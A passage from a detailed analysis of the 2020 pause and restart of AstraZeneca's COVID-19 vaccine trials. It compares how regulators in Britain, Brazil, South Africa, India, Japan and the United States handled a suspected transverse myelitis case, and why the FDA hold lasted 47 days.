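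Two studies with British data are more reassuring, though neither tested the question well. Li and colleagues found fewer than five cases after 3.78 million first doses in Britain, against the 7.6 they expected. If the vaccine had nearly doubled the rate, they should have seen about 14. However, their British data came from family doctors, who may record a hospital diagnosis late or not at all, and the team considered the numbers too small to analyse. Patone and colleagues studied hospital admissions and deaths in England after 20.4 million first doses. They found no clear increase in encephalitis, meningitis and myelitis combined. The rate was 1.07 times the usual one, compared with 2.7 times after a positive coronavirus test. However, myelitis may have been such a small part of that group that even a doubling of myelitis cases would hardly have changed the total.

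In *The association between acute transverse myelitis and COVID-19 vaccination in Korea*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2024) found a raised risk of acute transverse myelitis within 42 days of both adenovirus and mRNA vaccines. If they are right, the adenovirus is not the whole explanation. Their finding about mRNA vaccines conflicts with the Australian one, and both rest on so few cases that either could be wrong.

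In January 2022, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended adding a warning about transverse myelitis to the vaccine's product information, without waiting for consistent results from these larger studies. It had concluded from individual reports that a causal link was at least a reasonable possibility. The later evidence as a whole makes a small increase in transverse myelitis after the first dose more likely than not, at about one or two extra cases per million.

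The restarts exposed volunteers to very little danger from this illness. At 1.82 cases per million doses, giving 20,000 more people a first dose would cause about 0.04 cases. The later studies cannot show whether the vaccine harmed the woman in the September case. She fell ill after her second dose, while the Australian and multinational studies found increases in myelitis after the first. That difference does not rule out the vaccine as the cause, because people who develop myelitis after one dose seldom take another, which makes second doses look safer than they are.

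The later figures support the decision to resume more than the reasoning behind it. They put the risk at one or two per million, but nobody could have known that in September 2020, when the trial data were compatible with a risk several hundred times higher. Britain accepted that uncertainty and resumed after six days, while the United States did so after 47, though the extra 41 days could have done almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty.

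## How Britain, Brazil, South Africa, India and Japan restarted

Regulators in Britain, Brazil, South Africa and India let AstraZeneca's vaccine trials resume between 11 and 15 September 2020, and the Japanese trial followed on 2 October. All five restarts depended on the case of one volunteer in Britain. The British regulator, the MHRA, could question the volunteer's doctors, while regulators abroad had to work from documents and other people's conclusions.

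| Country | Who had to agree | Permission | Injections resumed | Conditions and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | MHRA and an ethics committee | 11 or 12 September, announced on 12 September | 14 September at the earliest | Further clinical information on the case; close watch for neurological illness |
| Brazil | Anvisa and Conep, the national research ethics body | 12 September | From 14 September | Continued monitoring by Anvisa |
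| South Africa | South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) and university ethics committees | By 15 September | 15 September | New consent form explaining the pause |
| India | Drugs Controller General | 15 September | By 2 October | Stricter screening, fuller consent form, closer monitoring |
| Japan | AstraZeneca, with the regulator's confirmation | Announced on 2 October | No separate date announced | None announced |

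Press accounts disagree because reporters counted from different days and meant different things by a restart. Daily Maverick's *South Africa resumes Oxford Covid-19 vaccine trial after reassurance on safety* (2020) said the whole process took less than a week, but dated the pause to 9 September, the day AstraZeneca announced it. Kahn (2020), in *With AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trials on hold in the U.S*, dated the British permission to 13 September. BioPharma-Reporter gave 14 September, which is reasonable as the date of the first injections. The Citizen's *Wits gets green light from the UK to resume Covid-19 vaccine trials* wrongly included the United States among the countries that had resumed by 12 September, when the American trial stayed closed for almost six more weeks.

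### Britain

The safety monitoring board for Oxford's trials met on 10 September and recommended resuming vaccination if the MHRA and the ethics committee agreed. By the next day, the MHRA had Oxford's request to restart and all the available data. That afternoon it consulted the Commission on Human Medicines, its outside expert advisers, who agreed with the board. The MHRA described these steps that evening in an email to Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer. The public inquiry into the pandemic later released the exchange (Van Tam 2025, *Oxford Vaccine Trials*).

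The Commission's one condition was that Oxford send further clinical information about the sick volunteer as soon as it had any. It also expected the board to watch closely for neurological illness. When the MHRA wrote to Van-Tam at 8.01 pm, the Commission's chair had not yet reviewed the formal approval, and Oxford could not resume injections before Monday 14 September. The usual figure of six days for the British pause therefore runs only to the public announcement on Saturday, and volunteers waited at least eight days for injections to resume.

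The MHRA took only one day to review the complete case file, but it already knew the trial. The title of the UK COVID-19 Inquiry's *Minutes of the Commission on Human Medicines meetings* (2025) indicates that the Commission had met on 10 September. Andrew Pollard, who led Oxford's trials, told the same inquiry that MHRA staff had been available at short notice throughout, so the agency was "already fully briefed" whenever a decision came up. He added that it had approved the first trial in seven days (*Witness Statement of Professor Sir Andrew Pollard*, 2025). Pollard is hardly a neutral judge of the agency that approved his work, but a regulator that had handled every change to the trial since April would read a new safety report faster than one new to the trial.

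The condition let Britain restart before the investigation was finished. Oxford had met all the conditions by 14 October, according to the Commission on Human Medicines' *Minutes of the meeting held on Wednesday 14th October 2020* (2020), which record a meeting of its expert group on COVID-19 vaccines. The MHRA had asked about less serious suspected reactions as well as the two neurological cases. Reviewers examined the neurological data first without knowing who had received which product, then again after being told. They found no sign of a specific neurological risk either time, which suggests that knowing the volunteers' study groups did not influence their conclusion. Some of the sick woman's test results were still outstanding a month after injections had resumed.

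One member at that meeting, Professor Lachmann, was a volunteer in Oxford's trial. She declared this, and the group let her take part. An invited expert who had begun consulting for GSK, a vaccine manufacturer, had to stand down. The group's rules barred members from holding personal interests in companies developing COVID-19 vaccines but did not exclude trial participants. Yet Lachmann had a closer personal stake in this vaccine's safety than a consultant to another company did. Being a volunteer might have made her want the trial to succeed, or made her more cautious than her colleagues because she had taken the risk herself.

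### British law on restarting

In 2020, a British sponsor needed approval to restart a trial it had paused itself. The 2004 clinical trials regulations required the MHRA and an ethics committee to approve any "substantial amendment" to a trial, and MHRA guidance treated a restart after a temporary halt as one. The sponsor had to supply evidence that resuming was safe. The MHRA then had up to 35 days to respond, so its one-day review of the Oxford case reflected priority and staffing rather than a legal deadline.

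Britain's amended clinical trial regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. They replaced the "substantial amendment" with the "substantial modification" and wrote joint review by the MHRA and an ethics committee into law. A sponsor that stopped a trial today over a suspected harm would still have to justify restarting it and wait for approval.

### Brazil

Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, heard about the British decision from Oxford. On 12 September it complained mildly that the British regulator, the MHRA, had not officially informed it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Universidade de Oxford retoma estudos de vacina contra covid-19*. Anvisa said AstraZeneca would have to apply for new consent before the Brazilian trial could resume, and that it expected the application in the coming days. Fiocruz, the public institute that was going to manufacture the vaccine in Brazil, learned of the restart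 from a statement by a university in São Paulo.

The gap arose because the MHRA, according to its email to Van-Tam, planned to tell foreign regulators only after Oxford had confirmed its restart, which the agency expected on Monday. It anticipated no publicity over the weekend and knew of no imminent decisions abroad. But Oxford and AstraZeneca announced the restart on Saturday, and Anvisa had to respond publicly to a decision it had not seen.

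Anvisa's experts met that same afternoon, according to the agency's notice in the Brazilian government's *Comunicado Interministerial*. They had information from the MHRA, the safety monitoring board and AstraZeneca. Congresso em Foco's *Anvisa aprova retomada do estudo da vacina de Oxford* reports that they considered the illness, its possible cause and the trial's overall safety data, and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Anvisa had no reports of serious adverse events among Brazilian volunteers at that point. It promised to follow all adverse events in the study and to act if a Brazilian volunteer became seriously ill.

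Conep, the ethics body, agreed on the same day. Both bodies told the trial's coordinators that every Brazilian centre could resume on Monday, according to the University of Oxford's *Brazilian trial of Oxford vaccine resumes*. About 4,600 people had joined the trial by then, less than half the number it eventually enrolled.

### South Africa

The South African trial had stopped because the safety monitoring board it shared with Britain recommended pausing every study it oversaw. During the pause, Shabir Madhi, who led the trial at Wits University in Johannesburg, said the decision to resume would depend on the board's recommendation, Medical Brief reported. Resuming also required agreement from SAHPRA, the national regulator, and the ethics committees of Wits and the University of Cape Town. All of them agreed, and injections resumed on Tuesday 15 September.

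SAHPRA could have refused the restart. A reply to South Africa's parliament, available through the People's Assembly, cites its powers to inspect trial sites and withdraw a trial's authorisation. Its reasons for approving the restart are not in the public record. When Wits University announced the approval, it gave the board's view that the British illness was "unlikely to be related to the vaccination process". Oxford had been more cautious in its information sheet for British volunteers, acknowledging that there might not be enough evidence to say for certain. If South African officials had only the shorter version, they based their approval on a more definite finding than the one British volunteers had received.

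The practical work of restarting is best documented in South Africa. The pause had delayed the enrolment of 206 people. Staff contacted those who had already passed screening, tested them again for COVID-19 and booked an injection if the result was negative. Volunteers whose second dose was due during the pause were outside the planned interval of 21 to 35 days, so each site had to file a report explaining why. Anyone joining the trial or returning for a second dose signed a consent form that explained the pause. The seven sites had sent volunteers updates by text message, with a telephone number for questions. One participant, Sharon Ekambaram, told Daily Maverick that she had found this "very reassuring".

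The new consent form mattered because volunteers had agreed to take part before anyone knew of a possible spinal injury. Even when a regulator finds a risk acceptable for a trial, each volunteer still has to decide whether to take it.

### India

When news of the pause broke, the Serum Institute of India, which ran the Indian trial, said that the trial was continuing and had met no problems. On 9 September V. G. Somani, the Drugs Controller General, sent the institute a formal notice. According to Indian press reports that quoted his letters, he asked why it had not told him about the illness in Britain and why he should not suspend its permission until it had established that volunteers were safe. The institute paused the trial the next day.

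On 11 September Somani went further and ordered the institute to stop recruiting. The institute had to monitor more closely the people it had already injected, and it needed clearance from the safety boards in both Britain and India before asking to resume. The Indian pause began as a sponsor's decision made under pressure and became a regulator's order within a day, which happened in no other country on this list.

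Somani lifted the order on 15 September after the two boards had given their views. The institute had to take extra care in screening volunteers, add information to the consent form, watch closely for similar illnesses and tell the regulator how it would treat such reactions. Kahn lists India among the countries whose trials had resumed by 2 October. AstraZeneca's *FDA authorises restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial* omits India's regulator from its list of those that had found it safe to resume, probably because the Indian trial belonged to the Serum Institute.

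Accountability justified Somani's demand for an Indian safety review, but the review could add almost nothing on whether the vaccine caused spinal inflammation, the question that had stopped the trials. Press reports said around 100 people had been injected in India. A group that small would very probably have had no cases even if the vaccine caused the condition in one recipient in a thousand, so India's useful evidence on the risk came from Britain.

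The episode also showed that the worldwide pause was incomplete. For about four days after Oxford and AstraZeneca stopped, the Serum Institute was free to keep giving people the same vaccine. Somani evidently had not heard about the illness from the institute, and he stepped in only after the press reported it.

### Japan

Japan took the longest of the five to restart. AstraZeneca announced the restart on 2 October, 26 days after the pause and 17 days after South Africa had resumed. Three weeks later, the company named Japan's regulator among those that had confirmed it was safe to proceed.

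It is less clear who decided to restart the trial in Japan than in the other countries. Under Japanese law, a sponsor notifies the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency of its trial plan, and the health ministry can order changes or a stop. AstraZeneca may not have needed a formal permit to end its own pause, and may have waited for the agency's agreement anyway. The company did not explain the delay. The regulator may have asked for more data, or AstraZeneca may have given priority to larger trials. The Japanese trial was small, so a few weeks' delay affected few volunteers and did little to delay an efficacy result.

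### How far the later regulators relied on Britain

Anvisa came closest to an independent review. Its experts considered the cause of the illness themselves and weighed it against the other safety data, but they did so in an afternoon and already had the MHRA's conclusions. In South Africa, the decision seems to have rested mostly on the shared board's advice. India required the British board's clearance. Japan had the most time for an independent assessment, but neither the company nor the regulator published one when the trial restarted.

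Other regulators had good reason to rely on Britain, because the woman, her scans and her doctors were all there. A regulator in Brasília or Pretoria could not usefully examine her, but it could check the British reasoning, look for similar illnesses among local volunteers and decide whether the risk was acceptable given the state of the local epidemic.

When regulators rely on one another, their agreement becomes weak evidence. Suppose each of five agencies had a one in ten chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous vaccine. The chance of all five making that mistake would be one in 100,000 if they judged independently, but still one in ten if four of them simply followed the first. The real situation was somewhere in between, probably closer to the second figure, because every agency used the same case file and three of the trials had the same safety board. When the American trial restarted,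 the University of Oxford (2020) stressed that the FDA had "reached the same conclusion" as other regulators, which readers could easily have taken for a series of separate confirmations.

Regulators had ways to share confidential data. American rules let the FDA give unpublished information to foreign agencies that promise in writing to protect it. The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities, a forum for the heads of national agencies, had held meetings on COVID-19 vaccines since March. Anvisa said during the pause that it was in contact with other medicines authorities, and it had the MHRA's information by the afternoon of 12 September.

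British and American regulators got their data from the sponsors rather than from each other. By 14 October, more than five weeks after the pause, the MHRA had held no discussions with the FDA about the September case. Its experts heard that the sponsors had given both agencies an identical set of reports on suspected reactions. This helped, but the MHRA could hardly have checked that the two sets matched without talking to the FDA. It also had no direct way to learn the FDA's concerns, which might have led it to reconsider its own decision.

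The MHRA inspected the conduct of Oxford's trials twice in 2020, and other regulators carried out their own reviews of the same work. Pollard has suggested that regulators could rely on each other more deliberately, by agreeing in advance to let one agency inspect for all of them in a pandemic. His argument is strong for inspections, because whether researchers kept proper records and followed the rules does not depend on which agency checks. It applies less well to restarts, because the right decision can depend on each country's epidemic.

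Britain also depended on the trials in Brazil and South Africa. On 29 September the MHRA's expert group accepted that the British efficacy assessment would pool those trials with Britain's own, for a total of about 20,000 participants, and would probably not include American results (Commission on Human Medicines, *Minutes of the meeting held on Tuesday 29th September 2020*, 2020). If Anvisa and SAHPRA had kept their trials closed, Britain would have had less evidence on which to approve the vaccine.

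### A death in Brazil

On 21 October Antônio Barra Torres, the head of Anvisa, confirmed that a Brazilian volunteer had died, but the trial continued. According to Congresso em Foco, he cited confidentiality and did not disclose the cause of death or which product the volunteer had received.

Brazilian newspapers reported that the volunteer was a doctor who had died of COVID-19 and had been in the comparison group. That fits the results Voysey and colleagues published in December, in which the only death from COVID-19 was in the comparison group. If the reports were right, Oxford's vaccine could not have caused the death, and the safety monitoring board, which could see the study groups, had no reason to recommend a pause. Because the trial continued, the public could guess that the volunteer had been in the comparison group. If a sponsor pauses only when the sick or dead volunteer had received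 the vaccine, its decision tends to reveal the volunteer's study group even when officials decline to disclose it.

Anvisa was willing to stop a trial when it lacked information. On Monday 9 November, it halted the Brazilian trial of CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine that the Butantan Institute in São Paulo was testing, because of a serious adverse event. It let the trial resume on Wednesday after Butantan supplied more details (Nascimento, 2020, *Brazil's sanitary regulator allows resumption of CoronaVac trials*). Because Anvisa alone had imposed the halt, and only on this trial, it could lift it without waiting for a decision abroad.

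## Why the United States held its trial for 47 days

By 15 September 2020, regulators in Britain, Brazil, South Africa and India had allowed trials of AstraZeneca's vaccine to resume. The American trial stayed closed until 23 October. The FDA gave no public reason for the wait, so any explanation has to rely on the law on stopping trials, a few remarks by named officials and many claims by anonymous sources. Together they suggest that the FDA did not have all the data it wanted until more than half of the 47 days had passed.

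### The rule on clinical holds

Section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the terms of a clinical hold. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, shows no change to the section since August 2009, so the same text applied in 2020. During a hold, a sponsor may not give the product to new volunteers, and people already in the trial should stop receiving it unless the FDA specifically allows them to continue for their own safety.

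The FDA can put a phase 3 trial on hold only for reasons on a fixed list. It can do so if volunteers face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. It can also act if the investigators are unqualified, if the handbook for trial doctors is misleading or incomplete, or if the trial's design clearly cannot answer its intended question. The ground about missing information matters most here, because under it the FDA could keep the trial on hold without believing that the vaccine was dangerous.

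Unless volunteers are in immediate and serious danger, FDA officials try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. The head of the responsible division can issue the order by telephone, with written reasons to follow within 30 days. To have the hold lifted, the sponsor must ask in writing and submit a "complete response" to the issues the order identified. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons, but this period does not begin if the response is only partial. Congress wrote the deadline into law, according to a 1998 FDA notice.

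If the FDA misses the deadline, the sponsor still has to wait for the agency's permission to restart the trial. A new trial, by contrast, may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the sponsor's application unless the agency objects.

FDA regulations also bar the agency from revealing that a company has applied to test a vaccine unless the application is already public, and from releasing the data in the file until the vaccine is licensed. AstraZeneca had publicised its trial, so FDA officials could confirm that it was on hold, but they routinely declined to comment on anything else. Their refusals are therefore not evidence for or against any account of the delay. However, the commissioner may release a summary of selected safety data when a pending question calls for public discussion, and could have done so here but apparently chose not to.

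### When the pause became a hold

In Senate testimony that Ren reported, NIH director Francis Collins said AstraZeneca's clinical hold began on 8 September. If he was right, the FDA ordered the hold within hours of its key officials learning about the pause from the news, which it could have done by telephone. But Collins did not work for the FDA, and he may have used "clinical hold" loosely to mean the company's own pause.

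Later statements make it clearer that AstraZeneca needed permission to resume. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, confirmed on 15 September that the trial was on hold, according to Georgia Bio's *U.S. FDA's Hahn plans 'significant' work with AstraZeneca in COVID-19 trial inquiry*. Bloomberg's *AstraZeneca's U.S. Trial Remains on Hold Pending Review by FDA* (2020) carried a statement made the same day by Moncef Slaoui, who led Operation Warp Speed, the US government's accelerated vaccine programme. He said the trial would resume when both the FDA and the independent safety monitors judged it safe. By 20 October, Reuters was describing a "regulatory hold" imposed by health authorities.

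AstraZeneca kept calling the September stop voluntary, even in the statement announcing the FDA's authorisation to restart, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *FDA authorises restart of the AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial*. The stop could have been both a voluntary pause and an FDA hold if the company paused first and the FDA then issued an order. Without an order, anything the FDA tells a sponsor about a trial is "solely advisory", so AstraZeneca could in principle have ended its own pause against the agency's advice. It was unlikely to do so, because it needed the FDA's approval for its vaccine and had a US government contract worth up to $1.2 billion. The FDA almost certainly issued a formal hold, probably on 8 or 9 September, but the order is not public.

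### The request for older data

The most specific explanation came on 30 September, when Taylor and Levine (2020) reported in *FDA widens U.S. safety inquiry into AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine*, citing three unnamed sources, that the FDA wanted safety data from earlier Oxford vaccines. Oxford's scientists had used the same modified chimpanzee adenovirus in experimental vaccines against influenza, Middle East respiratory syndrome and other diseases. The sources said the request did not mean the FDA suspected those vaccines of causing harm.

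AstraZeneca's reply partly supports them. The company said it was working with the FDA "to facilitate review of the information needed to make a decision", which confirms that a review was under way but not which data it covered. Fortune (2020) repeated the explanation two days later but took it from Reuters, so its report is not independent confirmation. Fortune also reported that the European Medicines Agency had just begun examining the vaccine's data for possible approval, while American volunteers still could not receive an injection.

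The request made scientific sense because, if the adenovirus rather than the coronavirus gene it carried had caused the British woman's spinal inflammation, people who had received the older vaccines could have suffered the same illness. The two reporters looked at six published papers on vaccines of this type and found one serious adverse event, which the researchers had judged unrelated to the vaccine. But papers only summarize the data. The sources said that reviews of this kind usually go through the raw data, where a reviewer might find an episode of numbness that was left out of the published paper.

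The older trials were probably small, so finding no cases of transverse myelitis in them would have offered little reassurance. The FDA's rules put the usual size of a phase 1 trial at 20 to 80 people. Six trials of that size would include at most 480 people, and no cases among them would exclude only a risk above roughly 1 in 160. The coronavirus trials had already excluded much smaller risks by September. The FDA's search was still sensible, because a second case would have been alarming. At a background rate of 5 per million a year, the chance of a coincidental case among 480 people followed for a year is about 1 in 400.

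Two of the three sources also said the data were not in the format the FDA required. The agency normally asks companies for standardised electronic files so that its reviewers can run the same analyses on every product. Oxford's researchers had probably not planned their small academic trials with an American application in mind, so someone would have had to convert the records. This explanation is plausible, but only those two sources support it.

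### Who was slow

The New York Times put more of the blame on AstraZeneca. In December, unnamed sources who knew about the company's talks with the FDA told the paper that AstraZeneca had been slow to provide all the data regulators wanted. Some of these sources may have been officials who preferred to see the company blamed. AstraZeneca replied that it shared all its data in a timely manner, but this was too general to settle the matter.

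On-the-record statements support part of this account. On 15 September, after Britain had restarted, Hahn said of the illness, "We don't have all facts". Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, had said that the company supplied the MHRA before the FDA. Both sides therefore agree that the FDA received the full file later than the MHRA, and disagree only about whether AstraZeneca could have sent it sooner.

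The 30-day deadline is another clue, and it does not depend on an anonymous source. If the FDA issued a formal hold and answered on time, AstraZeneca submitted its complete response no earlier than 23 September, at least 11 days after Britain announced its own restart.

Two more dates roughly divide the delay. Taylor and Levine's sources expected the older data to reach the FDA around 1 October. Reuters later obtained from British regulators a draft letter to trial volunteers, dated 14 October and signed by Oxford's vaccine team. It said the FDA had "completed their analysis". The Health Research Authority, which helps oversee medical research in Britain, had vetted the letter but could not confirm that Oxford had sent it, and AstraZeneca said it could not verify the contents.

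| Period | Length | What was probably happening | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September to about 1 October | 25 days | Oxford and AstraZeneca gathered data | Unnamed sources; remarks by Hahn and Soriot |
| About 1 to 14 October | 13 days | The FDA analysed the data | Oxford's draft letter |
| 14 to 23 October | 9 days | The FDA and AstraZeneca settled the terms of the restart | Unnamed source on changes to consent forms |

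These dates are approximate, and the first period may not be AstraZeneca's fault. Nobody has published the date the FDA asked for the older data. If it asked in mid-September, it caused part of the wait itself by widening its questions after the company had begun answering the original ones. Even if the sponsors caused the whole first period, the FDA took another 22 days, more than three times as long as the MHRA's entire pause.

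### Concern at the NIH

Avindra Nath, the NIH neurologist who had complained about the lack of information, voiced the clearest on-the-record worry. "The highest levels of NIH are very concerned," he told KFF Health News in mid-September (*NIH 'Very Concerned' About Serious Side Effect in Coronavirus Vaccine Trial*). He feared that a major complication could derail a vaccine that so many people were relying on.

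His institute was planning its own investigation, which could test whether antibodies from vaccinated people also attacked brain or spinal cord tissue. This might happen if some part of the vaccine resembled that tissue. William Schaffner, an infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University, said that if the vaccine did provoke such an attack, another case was likely once injections resumed, and a second case would end the trial.

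Nath's estimate that the work might take a month or two is weak evidence that the FDA waited for the results, even though it fits a restart in late October. The NIH had no blood or tissue from the British patient at that point, and no later account of the restart mentions any findings. The NIH also had no authority to lift the hold. Nath's account of the NIH's difficulty in getting samples is more useful, because it supports Fierce Biotech's suggestion that Britain and the United States might have diverged because they had unequal access to information and materials.

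American officials also had the precedent of 1976, when the government halted a mass vaccination campaign against swine flu after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Scientists eventually estimated the extra risk at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. That history would make any American regulator wary of a neurological illness after a new vaccine. A trial can also miss a risk that small. Among the 20,000 people due to receive AstraZeneca's vaccine in the United States, it would produce an average of 0.2 extra cases.

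### Distrust and the election

AstraZeneca reportedly did not mention the pause on the call of 8 September, which gave the FDA reason to doubt its candour. The New York Times wrote that a series of such blunders had damaged the relationship. The FDA apparently asked for raw records and checked them itself, as a regulator is likely to do when it distrusts a sponsor, but it might have done the same if it had been on excellent terms with AstraZeneca. One of Taylor and Levine's sources said the request simply showed that the FDA was "being thorough". Distrust probably made the review harder for the company, though nobody has identified a specific request that resulted from it or how many days it added.

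Political pressure could have either shortened or lengthened the hold. President Trump had promised that a vaccine might be available before the election on 3 November, and Scientific American's *Scientists React to Halt of Leading Coronavirus Vaccine Trial* noted fears that US agencies would face pressure to approve one before the trials were complete. The FDA denied that politics was interfering with its work. However, officials who wanted to restore public confidence had reason to show that they would not be rushed.

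Some of them presented the stop as good news. Collins called it "Exhibit A" of the government's refusal to compromise on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Halted coronavirus vaccine study shows 'no compromises' on safety, NIH says* (2020). After such statements, a restart within days might have looked careless. But no source, named or unnamed, has claimed that the FDA prolonged the hold for appearances. The timing is also slight evidence against the idea, because an agency worried about seeming to help the president could have waited 11 more days, until the election was over.

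### The comparison with Johnson & Johnson

Johnson & Johnson's trial is a rough test of whether the FDA was simply slow. The company was testing another adenovirus vaccine in a trial planned for 60,000 volunteers. It announced a pause on 12 October because one volunteer had an unexplained illness. It announced the restart on 23 October, the same day as AstraZeneca's but after only 11 days. According to Zimmer and colleagues, the company had found "no clear cause" for the illness. Its chief scientific officer, Paul Stoffels, said nobody at the company knew whether the volunteer had received the vaccine or a placebo.

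Both companies dealt with the same regulator in the same month, before the same election. If fear of the political consequences had been enough to keep a trial closed, it should have kept Johnson & Johnson's closed too. An illness whose cause was not fully explained was evidently not enough either.

But the two cases differed in ways that could account for much of the gap. AstraZeneca had to explain two neurological illnesses in the same trial, while Johnson & Johnson had only one illness to explain. AstraZeneca also depended on Oxford for the patient's records and for data on older vaccines, whereas Johnson & Johnson sponsored the trial in which its volunteer fell ill. By the second half of October, the FDA had already spent weeks studying the possible neurological effects of an adenovirus vaccine.

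The two pauses also differed legally. Johnson & Johnson said its pause was voluntary, and a spokesman told Reuters on 20 October that the company was reviewing medical information before deciding whether to restart. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the FDA had imposed a clinical hold. The 11 days therefore show how quickly a sponsor could end its own pause with the FDA watching, but not how quickly the FDA could lift a hold. The comparison weakens the political explanation and is consistent with the explanation about data. The FDA may still have been slow, since 22 days passed between the expected arrival of AstraZeneca's data and the restart, twice the length of Johnson & Johnson's whole pause.

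Restarting a trial quickly was not necessarily the right decision. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended a ten-day pause in the public use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six recipients developed rare blood clots in the brain together with low platelet counts (Shay, Gee and colleagues, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, 2021). The company's scientists later reported that the volunteer whose illness had stopped the company's trial in October 2020 had received the vaccine and suffered a clot of this kind. Reviewers had examined what may have been the first case but could not recognise it. A longer pause might not have helped, because they had only one case to examine.

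### The American safety monitoring board

The safety monitoring board for AstraZeneca's American trial also oversaw trials of some competitors' vaccines. The US government had set up a single 11-member board for all the coronavirus vaccine trials it funded, according to *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials* (2021). *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists the trials of Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and Sanofi. KFF Health News' *These Secret Safety Panels Will Pick the COVID Vaccine Winners* reported that the chair was Richard Whitley, a specialist in children's infectious diseases at the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

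Unlike the board for Oxford's trials, this board could compare different companies' vaccines. If a volunteer in Johnson & Johnson's trial had developed transverse myelitis, the same experts would have known about the AstraZeneca case and could have asked whether adenovirus vaccines in general were the cause.

In September the board had very little evidence from AstraZeneca's American trial, which had only just begun, so it needed the British case file to judge the risk, as the FDA did. Slaoui had said that both the board and the FDA would have to be satisfied before the trial could resume. *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine clinical trial resumes at UW* (2020), a notice from UW School of Medicine and Public Health, one of the trial sites, confirms that both an independent safety board and the FDA completed reviews. Neither Slaoui nor the notice gives a date for the board's advice, so it is unclear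 whether the board was ready to restart before the FDA was.

AstraZeneca amended the trial's protocol in mid-September, during the hold. Under the original protocol, the independent monitors would first check whether the vaccine worked after about 40 volunteers had caught COVID-19. The amendment raised that number to 75. The company did not say why. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland who had no part in the trial, thought safety was probably a major reason. Waiting for more infections would give the monitors more safety data before they could recommend ending the trial early because the vaccine was working.

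### The terms of the restart

On 23 October, AstraZeneca announced that the FDA had reviewed the safety data from all the trials worldwide and concluded that the American trial could safely resume. Miessler noted in *AstraZeneca Resumes U.S. COVID-19 Vaccine Trial* that neither the company nor the agency shared any findings. The FDA issued no immediate statement of its own, so the public learned of its conclusion from AstraZeneca.

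Unnamed sources explained the reasoning. One told The Wall Street Journal that FDA officials had not found the vaccine responsible for the neurological symptoms but could not rule out a link, according to KTVU's *FDA allows AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial to resume in US*. Two vaccine experts gave Zimmer and colleagues much the same account. Some coverage that day was less cautious, reporting that the illnesses appeared to be unrelated to the vaccine.

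The restart came with new safeguards, though again only unnamed sources described them. A source told Reuters that the FDA was requiring the researchers to add information about the British illness to the consent forms. The Wall Street Journal's source said the researchers would also have to watch participants for related neurological problems. Experts cited by Zimmer and colleagues said the FDA had advised AstraZeneca to alert volunteers to weakness and numbness, which might be signs of a milder case. The accounts differ on whether the FDA required or advised these steps, but the difference probably mattered little in practice while the agency could still refuse to lift the hold.

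The University of Oxford announced in *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020) that the "FDA has now reached the same conclusion as other international regulators." The sources support this. British reviewers had also found too little evidence to say whether the vaccine had caused the illness, and India and South Africa had also restarted with fuller consent forms. The older vaccine data apparently did not change the FDA's conclusion, although the agency could not have known that before reviewing them.

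Oxford's draft letter of 14 October had already used almost the same words, nine days before the FDA authorised the restart. If Oxford sent the letter, volunteers in Britain learned the FDA's conclusion before volunteers in the American trial did. The University of Wisconsin, one of the American sites, told participants in a notice on 23 October that staff would contact them to give them the latest information and book their appointments.

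## What the longer US hold cost and what it gained

American volunteers waited slightly longer than the official hold lasted. Falsey and colleagues report that the FDA imposed the hold on 9 September 2020 and lifted it on 23 October, but injections did not resume until 28 October, 52 days after AstraZeneca paused the trial. By then Pfizer and Moderna had almost finished recruiting for their large US trials. The United States authorised both of their vaccines in December but never authorised AstraZeneca's. The hold is only one of several possible reasons.

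### Late second doses and lost enrolment

Falsey and colleagues counted 775 participants who were between their two injections when the hold began. According to the University of Wisconsin's *UW set to resume enrollment for AstraZeneca’s investigational COVID-19 vaccine* (2020), 36 people at that site had received one injection and kept coming in for check-ups and blood tests throughout the pause.

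The protocol set the second injection four weeks after the first, with up to a week's leeway. Everyone whose second injection was delayed by the hold waited at least 52 days between doses, so those who had received the vaccine spent more than three extra weeks with only one dose. The delay does not seem to have harmed them. In this group the vaccine reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 78.1 per cent, about the same as in the whole trial, although the confidence interval is wide (49.2 to 90.6 per cent).

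The larger loss was in recruitment. In early December, The New York Times reported that the trial was halfway to its goal of 30,000 people. It finished enrolling on 15 January 2021 with 32,451, which works out to about 400 new participants a day after the restart. At that rate, 41 more days would have added about 16,000 people, and AstraZeneca would have nearly finished enrolling by early December.

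### What the American trial found

Falsey and colleagues counted the participants who developed symptoms and tested positive at least 15 days after their second injection, excluding anyone who had already been infected. By 5 March 2021 there were 73 such cases among 17,662 people in the vaccine group (about 0.41 per cent) and 130 among 8,550 in the saltwater group (about 1.52 per cent). The vaccine's efficacy, meaning the proportion by which it lowered the risk, was 74.0 per cent after adjustment for how long each person was followed, with a 95 per cent interval of 65.3 to 80.5. Among people aged 65 or over it was 83.5 per cent. Eight people in the saltwater group and none in the vaccine group had severe COVID-19.

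The trial also gave some reassurance about transverse myelitis, the illness that had stopped it. Neurological events of special interest occurred within 28 days of a dose in 0.5 per cent of the vaccine group and 0.4 per cent of the placebo group, and Falsey and colleagues found no sign of extra transverse myelitis cases. But if the vaccine causes only one or two extra cases per million, as later studies suggest, a trial with 21,587 vaccine recipients had almost no chance of detecting them.

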